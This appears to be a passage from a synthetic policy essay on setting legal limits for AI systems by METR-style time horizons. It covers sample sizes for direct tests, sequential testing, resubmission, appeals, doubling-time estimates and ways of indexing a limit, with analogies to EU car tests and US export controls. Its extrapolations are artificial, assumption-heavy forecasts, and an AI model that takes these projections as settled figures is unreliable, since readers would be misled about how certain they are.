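The further test can avoid the fitted curve. A regulator who wants to know whether a system's 50% horizon exceeds 24 hours can give it many tasks that take people about 24 hours and count how often it succeeds. The result then doesn't depend on the curve's slope or on careless mistakes in one-minute tasks.

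The difficulty is the number of tasks. Suppose the regulator accepts a 5% chance of wrongly ruling that a system with exactly 50% success differs from 50%, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a system whose true success rate is *p*. If each task gets one attempt and the tasks are independent, the number required is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

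For *p* = 0.6, this gives about 190 tasks. The table converts other success rates into horizons, using a slope of 0.6 and a 24-hour limit.

| True success at 24 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Progress beyond the limit | Independent tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 34 hours | 2 months | about 780 |
| 60% | 47 hours | 4 months | about 190 |
| 70% | 99 hours | 8 months | about 47 |
| 80% | 242 hours | 13 months | about 20 |

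When a system's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, it is hard to tell whether the system is just over the legal limit. A system with twice the legal horizon can succeed only 10 percentage points more often on tasks of the legal length than a system exactly at the limit. Even if the 31 longest tasks in METR's January 2026 suite had all been independent 24-hour tasks, a test using them would have reliably detected a system over the limit only if its horizon was nearly six times the limit.

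Tasks also come in families, which further raises the number needed. If each family has *m* tasks whose results have a correlation of ρ, the regulator needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many. With three tasks per family, about METR's average, and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the 190 tasks become roughly 310. Writing one task per family uses money more efficiently. At the $30,000 per task estimated above for timing people on 40-hour work, 190 tasks would cost about $5.8 million, though a regulator could spread that over every system it tests near the same limit.

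Cotra counted how many of 19 long tasks Opus 4.6 solved. If the model passed half of its attempts at the ten tasks it solved only some of the time, its average success rate over all 19 was 47%, with a 95% interval of very roughly 30% to 65%. A direct test this small also can't settle whether Opus 4.6 exceeds an eight-hour limit, although its result is easy to explain to a judge.

The result of a direct test still depends on how precisely its writers specify the tasks. Cotra points to agents that have built a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, and attributes their success to how precisely such tasks define the result. The same system could exceed a limit when tested on equally precise 24-hour tasks and stay under it when tested on vaguer ones. Cotra also doubts that many projects lasting several months are single tasks, since people normally divide them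 up. A direct test is therefore a good way to enforce a limit of days, but perhaps not one of months.

### Testing in stages

The laboratory can use fewer tasks by stopping when the answer is clear. But it should not simply check after every batch and stop at the first significant result, because five checks, each with a 5% error rate, give a system right at the limit about a 14% chance of a wrong ruling. The standard of evidence has to account for the number of checks.

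A good way to decide close cases is to give the system independent tasks, one at a time and in random order, until passes outnumber failures by eight or failures outnumber passes by eight. The laboratory rules the system above the limit in the first case and below it in the second. This assumes the regulator accepts that it can't distinguish between systems that succeed between 40% and 60% of the time at the legal length, which in the 24-hour example means horizons of about 12 to 47 hours. Each pass is 1.5 times as likely from a 60% system as from a 40% one, and each failure is 1.5 times as likely from the 40% system, so a lead of eight makes the results 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as likely from one as from the other.

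| True success at the legal length | Average number of tasks | Chance of a ruling above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37 | 4% |
| 50% | 64 | 50% |
| 60% | 37 | 96% |
| 80% | 13 | Over 99.9% |

The ruling on a system exactly at the limit is unavoidably arbitrary. The test also needs a maximum length. If the laboratory stops after 120 tasks, a system at the limit has about a one-in-eight chance of still being undecided, and the statutory default then applies.

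The EU checks cars already on the road in a similar way. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023), authorities test up to ten cars from a family and must test at least three before passing it. After each result, they use a chart to determine whether the family passes, fails or remains undecided. A family fails immediately if one car reaches 2.5 times the limit or two cars reach 1.3 times the limit. If there is no outcome within 12 months, the authority closes the file unless it decides to finish testing within the next six months.

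### Submitting until one passes

A developer whose system fails narrowly will want to try again. Suppose the system's true horizon is 36 hours, the limit is 24, the test has a factor-of-two interval, and the law simply compares the estimate with the limit. The system has about a 13% chance of passing a single test. If the developer can submit it five times, with new tasks each time, its chance of passing at least once is 49%. If the regulator instead averages the five results, the chance of passing falls to about 0.5%.

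A company could wait for each new version of the task suite and resubmit. Repeating the test on the same tasks would help it much less.

The EU's car rules stop testers from repeating a test until they get the result they want. For each type of test, only the first valid test of any one car counts. Testers must report every test, including failed and invalid ones, and may contribute results to only one open procedure at a time for a given vehicle family and test type. An AI law could likewise require a laboratory to add new results to the old ones. It could also treat lightly modified versions of a model as the same system unless the developer shows that they differ.

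A sentence in the statute can prevent smaller disputes over rounding. Opus 4.6's horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, which rounds to 12 hours, so a ban on horizons of "12 hours or more" would cover it only if the figure were rounded. The laboratory should apply the rule to the unrounded figure and round only for publication. The statute should also specify whether a system exactly at the limit is legal. Under OIML's convention it is, unless the specification provides otherwise. The ends of a bootstrap interval shift slightly with each run because the draws are random, so the regulator should fix the number of rounds and the starting seed.

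### Appeals

After a car family's tests end, the European Commission gives the authority 10 working days to open a detailed investigation with the manufacturer, and 60 working days to finish it. The authority may run additional tests under similar conditions, and the manufacturer gets a chance to prove that its cars comply. If they don't, the manufacturer has 45 working days to submit a plan to fix them.

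An AI developer would mostly challenge individual tasks, with some justification, since METR has had to repair many of its own. But the developer would challenge only the tasks its system passed. If the system passed 32 of 60 tasks and the developer got five of those 32 removed for faulty scoring, the success rate would fall from 53% to 49%, even if five of the system's failures were also due to faulty scoring. An appeal should therefore trigger a review of every task in the test by experts who don't know which ones the system passed. The developer can't see secret tasks, but it could appoint one of these experts under a duty of confidentiality.

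Sixty working days is nearly three months. If the best time horizons double every four months, they would grow by about 60% in that period, and the developer might have replaced the disputed system by then. The temporary conditions should stay in force during an appeal, since otherwise a company could appeal every ruling and sell the system in the meantime.

### Updated models

A pass covers only the version tested, but developers update models often, and a full test for each update would be slow. A quicker check is to compare the old and new versions on the same tasks, which cancels part of the error. If the upper end of the old version's interval was 12 hours and the limit is 24, the horizon could double without exceeding the limit. The regulator could then allow updates without a full test as long as the comparison rules out a doubling.

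Each new version has to be compared with the last version that took the full test, not with the previous update. Ten updates that each lengthen the horizon by 10% would multiply it by 2.6, though none would look important alone. A system that passed only under temporary conditions has no margin, so each new version should go straight to the test at the legal length.

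## Setting the number and keeping it current

A single product gets closer to a legal limit through small updates, and the whole industry does so as new models are released. A legislature choosing a limit in hours therefore needs to know how fast the longest time horizons are growing.

### Rival estimates of the doubling time

The main estimates all use METR's data and differ mostly in their starting point. In January 2026, METR compared the trend on its old and new task suites. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them.

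| Models counted | Doubling time, 2025 suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days (suite lacks the oldest models, so METR kept their old figures) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row is the seven-month doubling time from METR's 2025 paper. Growth is faster the later the count starts, and the last row rests on only a few models. The new tasks also sped up the trend, because they lowered the estimates for old versions of GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, based on METR's public data. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of treating the human times, and each changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Choosing between 89 and 196 days is therefore mostly a judgement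 about which past years the next few will resemble.

The table below shows how quickly time horizons grew from one leading model to the next. The first three rows use Lee's rounded horizons. The fourth uses Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models available in November 2026, which Naam reproduces.

| Step | Time between them | Growth in 50% horizon | Implied doubling time |
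|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 21 months | 4 minutes to 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 8 months | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 months | 3 hours to 12 hours | 3.0 months |
| Opus 4.6 to the strongest models of November 2026 | 9 months | 12 hours to 30–40 hours | 5 to 7 months |

The slowdown in the last row is probably not real. Todd worked from a capability index rather than timed tasks, and the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Correcting for noise in the human times lowered that estimate to about eight hours. If eight hours is right, the last two steps imply doubling times of about 4.2 months and 4 to 5 months, and the apparent acceleration and slowdown mostly disappear. Lee similarly wrote in April that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

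Direct measurements of the newest systems are scarce. In early September, METR's time-horizon page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon, and METR warned there that the page should not be treated as a complete record of the most capable models. Newsroom America reports that the November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

A long horizon also doesn't make a system a competent employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from her employer, Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, including the two that top Epoch's capability index.

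### Why the growth might be exponential

METR uses an exponential trend, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, because it fitted the data for models released from 2019 to March 2025 better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which approaches infinity at a definite date. METR also rejected the S-shaped curve that many people expect. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so with no slowdown yet in the data, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

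Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, supply a possible mechanism. It works like Ord's half-life formula, but with a chance of failure for each token the model writes instead of each minute a person would need. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing a task of *T* tokens is

$$p = e^{-LT}, \qquad L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*L* is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. *C* is its effective training compute, which counts better methods and hardware as well as more spending. *A* and α are constants from earlier studies of how loss falls as training grows. Setting *p* to one half and solving for *T* gives the 50% horizon in tokens:

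$$T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{L} = \frac{\ln 2}{A}\,C^{\alpha}$$

Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can finish. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the horizon also grows exponentially.

The mechanism explains the shape of the trend much better than its speed. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times more compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the horizon would double about every 23 months. Doubling it every four months would require a 90-fold increase three times a year, so something else must be lowering the error rate. Reasoning models are the obvious candidate, since Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which Ord later stopped assuming for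 AI agents.

The trend is not guaranteed to continue. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major brake on algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. The researchers also said that their understanding of those obstacles changed several times during the study and that they have little confidence in the conclusion.

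### How long a fixed limit lasts

The formula for the life of a task suite also works for a legal limit. The time left is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the best current horizon and the limit. Starting from 12 hours, the best measured in February 2026:

| Limit | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
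| 40 hours (a working week) | 5 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 11 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 22 months | 30 months | 52 months |

AI systems can pass a legal limit before the law takes effect. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about nine months after the governor signed its final amendments. If it had included a 40-hour limit and time horizons doubled every four months, the best systems would go from 12 hours at signing to about 57 hours by the time the law took effect.

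If time horizons double every four months, they double 15 times in five years. A limit that the frontier would take five years to reach would therefore have to start 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times above it. With the frontier at 12 hours, that is nearly 400,000 hours of human work, or about 200 working years. Even at seven months per doubling, the limit would have to start at about 4,600 hours, more than two working years. No laboratory could time people on tasks that long, so nobody could tell whether a system had crossed the limit.

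ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that moves the date when models reach any limit by about five months. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect on higher limits. If the doubling time is seven months instead of four, a 24-hour limit lasts three months longer and a 2,000-hour limit nearly two years longer.

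The doubling time may itself shrink if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months. Then *n* doublings take

$$4 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{0.1}$$

months, which never exceeds 40 however large *n* becomes. The limit 33,000 times above the frontier would last 32 months instead of 60. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes much further: if the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. She presents this as what the simple arithmetic implies. A legislature doesn't have to believe it to see that a fixed limit's expected life is closer to a best case than to an average.

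### Whether a short life is a defect

A reporting duty at 40 hours would first cover a few leading companies, then many more. Fogelson and colleagues note that smaller, openly available models have matched expensive ones after a short delay, often less than a year. Their mathematics also suggests why any fixed line eventually stops separating large developers from small ones. Success on tasks of a given length can't exceed 100%, so as all models improve, the strongest and the cheap ones end up with similar success rates. Within about two years, the duty might cover ordinary AI office assistants, and officials would have to find the few important reports among hundreds of routine ones.

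If the threshold is meant to track the most advanced systems, it becomes defective once many systems cross it, because it no longer describes the group lawmakers had in mind. If it marks a danger, more systems crossing it is no reason to raise it, just as the permitted amount of lead in drinking water doesn't rise because more wells exceed it. When a tenth company crosses a well-founded danger limit, ten companies pose the danger, and a government that raised the limit to save itself work would remove the protection just as more people needed it.

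The argument depends on the limit being well founded. The Center for AI Policy's 12-hour figure was tested in February 2026, and METR judged the risk of catastrophe from automated research to be very low at that level. If 12 hours had been a ban, the sensible response would have been to re-examine the evidence and probably raise the limit. Lawmakers need a way to correct a limit that turns out to be wrong, but it should not let them change a limit merely because it is inconvenient.

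### Ways to move the number

Legislators can set a fixed number and change it by amending the law, or they can write a formula that updates it based on the date, the performance of the best current system or evidence about risk. They can also let an agency set the number.

| Rule | Speed | What a company can know in advance | Main opening for capture | Likely legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
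| Fixed | A new act each time | The exact number | Lobbying when the act passes | Individual test results |
| Date schedule | Automatic | The number on any future date | Lobbying over the assumed growth rate | Individual test results |
| Follows the frontier | With each new leading model | Little, since rivals' models decide it | Whoever controls the strongest model | The measurement of the leading model |
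| Follows risk evidence | After the evidence arrives | The criteria, but not the number | Companies that hold the evidence | Whether the evidence meets the criteria |
| Agency update | Months | The number until the next rule | Steady pressure on officials | The agency's powers and reasoning |

A date schedule is the simplest kind of index. The act could set the limit at 40 hours for the first year and double it at a fixed interval, with every value printed in an annex. Companies could plan years ahead, and officials would have no discretion to abuse. But every later limit would depend on one growth rate, chosen at the start. With METR's estimate of 196 days per doubling, a 40-hour limit would rise to about 530 hours after two years. With its estimate of 89 days, the limit would rise to about 11,800 hours.

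If lawmakers misjudge how quickly horizons double, the limit can rise too slowly or too quickly. Suppose the limit starts at 40 hours and the best system at 12. If lawmakers assume horizons double every seven months and they actually double every four, systems reach the limit after about 16 months, which is later than the seven months under a fixed limit but still soon. If lawmakers assume four months and the true figure is seven, then after two years the limit is 2,560 hours and the best system's horizon is about 130, so the rule covers no systems.

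Forecasters have trouble predicting time horizons even with good data. In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, already above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours, roughly where Todd puts the strongest models now. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* records a worse miss on a different measure, the length of task that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters expected 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September they put GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. A schedule based on their forecast would have been about three years behind within five months.

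### Following the frontier

Regulators don't need to forecast progress if they tie the limit to the most capable system. The limit might be half the longest horizon that any system has officially achieved. If the longest were 12 hours, the limit would cover every system with a horizon of at least six. This suits a reporting duty, because the number of systems covered stays about the same as all systems improve. The EU's test for systemic risk already takes this approach without a number, since it covers models that match the most advanced ones.

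For a danger limit, the same rule lets dangerous systems through. A 12-hour system covered in February would fall below the line once the leading system passed 24 hours, perhaps four months later, though its abilities had not changed. Setting the line above the frontier is worse. If the law banned only systems with more than twice the best existing horizon, a company could release a series of models, each with a horizon 90% longer than the last. Five legal releases would multiply the horizon by about 25, from 12 hours to nearly 300.

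A frontier index also rewards the company with the strongest model for scoring as high as possible, since a higher score loosens the rule for itself and everyone else, whereas a fixed limit encourages developers to make their models look weak. A company could also tighten or loosen the rule by choosing when to release a model, and the statute would have to specify whether unreleased systems count, such as those METR studied at Anthropic.

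Measurement error makes this worse, because the limit depends on the estimate for a single model, usually the one the suite measures least well. For Opus 4.6, half its measured horizon could have been anything from under three hours to 33 hours. The highest of several noisy results also tends to be too high, because the leading model is there partly by luck. The median of the top five systems would be steadier than the maximum.

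A public body would have to produce the figure. Indexing is common in law. US income-tax brackets, for example, have risen with inflation since 1985, but they use price data that a government bureau collects. METR is a private charity with limited capacity, and since the Supreme Court's 1936 decision in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, American courts have been wary of laws that let private bodies set binding rules.

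One change deals with most of the objection. The reporting line can follow the frontier up to a ceiling:

$$L_t = \min\left(\tfrac{1}{2}H_t,\; 40\text{ hours}\right)$$

where *Hₜ* is the best official horizon at the time. With the leader at 12 hours the line is at six, and with the leader at 60 it is at 30. Once the leader passes 80 hours the line stops rising, and every system above 40 hours must report however common such systems become. Lawmakers would be accepting more paperwork later in exchange for never losing sight of a system above the ceiling.

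### Following the evidence of risk

The remaining kind of index moves the limit when facts about danger change. The limit might fall if investigators traced a serious attack to a system below it, and rise if defenders got faster at finding and removing self-copying agents. In principle this is the best rule for a danger limit, because it ties the number to the harm the limit is meant to prevent.

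Anthropic's policy shows how hard such criteria are to apply. As Cotra summarises it, the policy's threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and that AI plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs. Rodriguez reported that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but Cotra quotes the company's stock-market filing as saying only that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that Anthropic has crossed it.

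Much of the difficulty is in measuring "twice". Infobae reports that the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it included unreleased models. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so comparing with those years could overstate the speed-up. The policy's reference to the fastest earlier rate guards against this, but people still have to agree on which period had that rate.

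Companies also hold the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outside evaluators get access at the companies' discretion. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access much like an employee's, which Mother Jones considers far from the independence required of bank examiners. Some critics doubt that METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs. If a legal limit could change only on such evidence, a company could keep the limit in place by delaying disclosure. A statute could reduce that advantage by letting the regulator assume the worse case wherever a company withholds data.

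### Letting an agency decide

An agency can weigh all of this and act in months, but it must show that the legislature gave it the power to do so. The dispute over the margin in Europe's road tests was about that power. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision stopped judges from deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A statute should therefore state that the agency may change the number, list the evidence it must consider, and cap how far it may move the number in one step.

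Agencies also hear far more from the companies they regulate than from anyone else. Raising a danger limit pleases the developers just below it, while the people the limit protects are scattered and may not notice. An act can counter this by letting the agency lower a danger limit at once, subject to later review, but raise the limit only after publishing evidence that the danger has fallen or that the old number was wrong.

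### What happened to earlier limits

The United States has tried for decades to keep a technical limit current in its controls on computer exports. In the 1990s the government rated computers for these controls in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer rated above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in countries such as China and Russia. The government kept that limit for three and a half years, then raised it five times between July 1999 and January 2002, when it reached 190,000 MTOPS.

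Over the six years the limit doubled about every 15 months on average, but almost all of the increase came in the last 30 months, when it doubled every seven or eight months. The delay brought ordinary products under the controls. In 1999 Apple's new desktop, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to be restricted for dozens of countries, and Apple used this in an advertisement. Congress had slowed revisions further in 1997 by requiring the president to wait 180 days after notifying it before certain increases took effect. It later cut the wait to 60 days. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow almost threefold during a 180-day wait and more than a thousandfold in three and a half years without a revision.

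The United States raised the performance limit in its export controls on computers, but the controls still had a loophole. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective, partly because buyers could link many permitted machines into one powerful cluster. In 2006 the government replaced the unit it used to measure computer performance. A time-horizon law could fail in the same way if people combined many agents below the limit, so an agency needs authority to change the test as well as the number.

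The more recent controls on AI chips show how companies respond to a fixed number. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another. Within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the connection slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The government closed this loophole a year later by dropping that test and measuring processing power instead. At the current pace, AI time horizons double three times in a year.

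Europe's AI Act gives the Commission a quicker route and, unlike in the emissions case, clear legal authority. The Commission can amend the compute figure of 10²⁵ operations through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by the legislation, so that the threshold keeps up with better algorithms and hardware. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Horizons would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 during that wait, not counting the time needed to write the act. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews unless Parliament or the member states oppose it, and either can revoke it earlier.

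California leaves changes to SB 53's definitions to its legislature. A yearly review, which starts by 1 January 2027, can only recommend them. California bills normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a recommendation made on the first deadline would usually become law in January 2028 at the earliest. By then, horizons doubling every four months would have grown eightfold. That delay is tolerable for a limit on compute, since a company decides how much to spend on training long before the model exists. It is too long for a limit in hours, unless lawmakers had initially left room for about eightfold growth.

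Annual reviews are the wrong schedule because horizons may change a little or a lot in a year. An act could instead start a review when the longest official horizon reaches an eighth of the limit. That leaves three doublings before the limit, which would take about a year if horizons double every four months, or nine months if they double every 89 days. For a 40-hour limit, the review would start at five hours. On METR's January 2026 estimate, Claude Opus 4.5 was already past five hours at its release in November 2025, a year before Todd put the strongest models at 30 to 40 hours.
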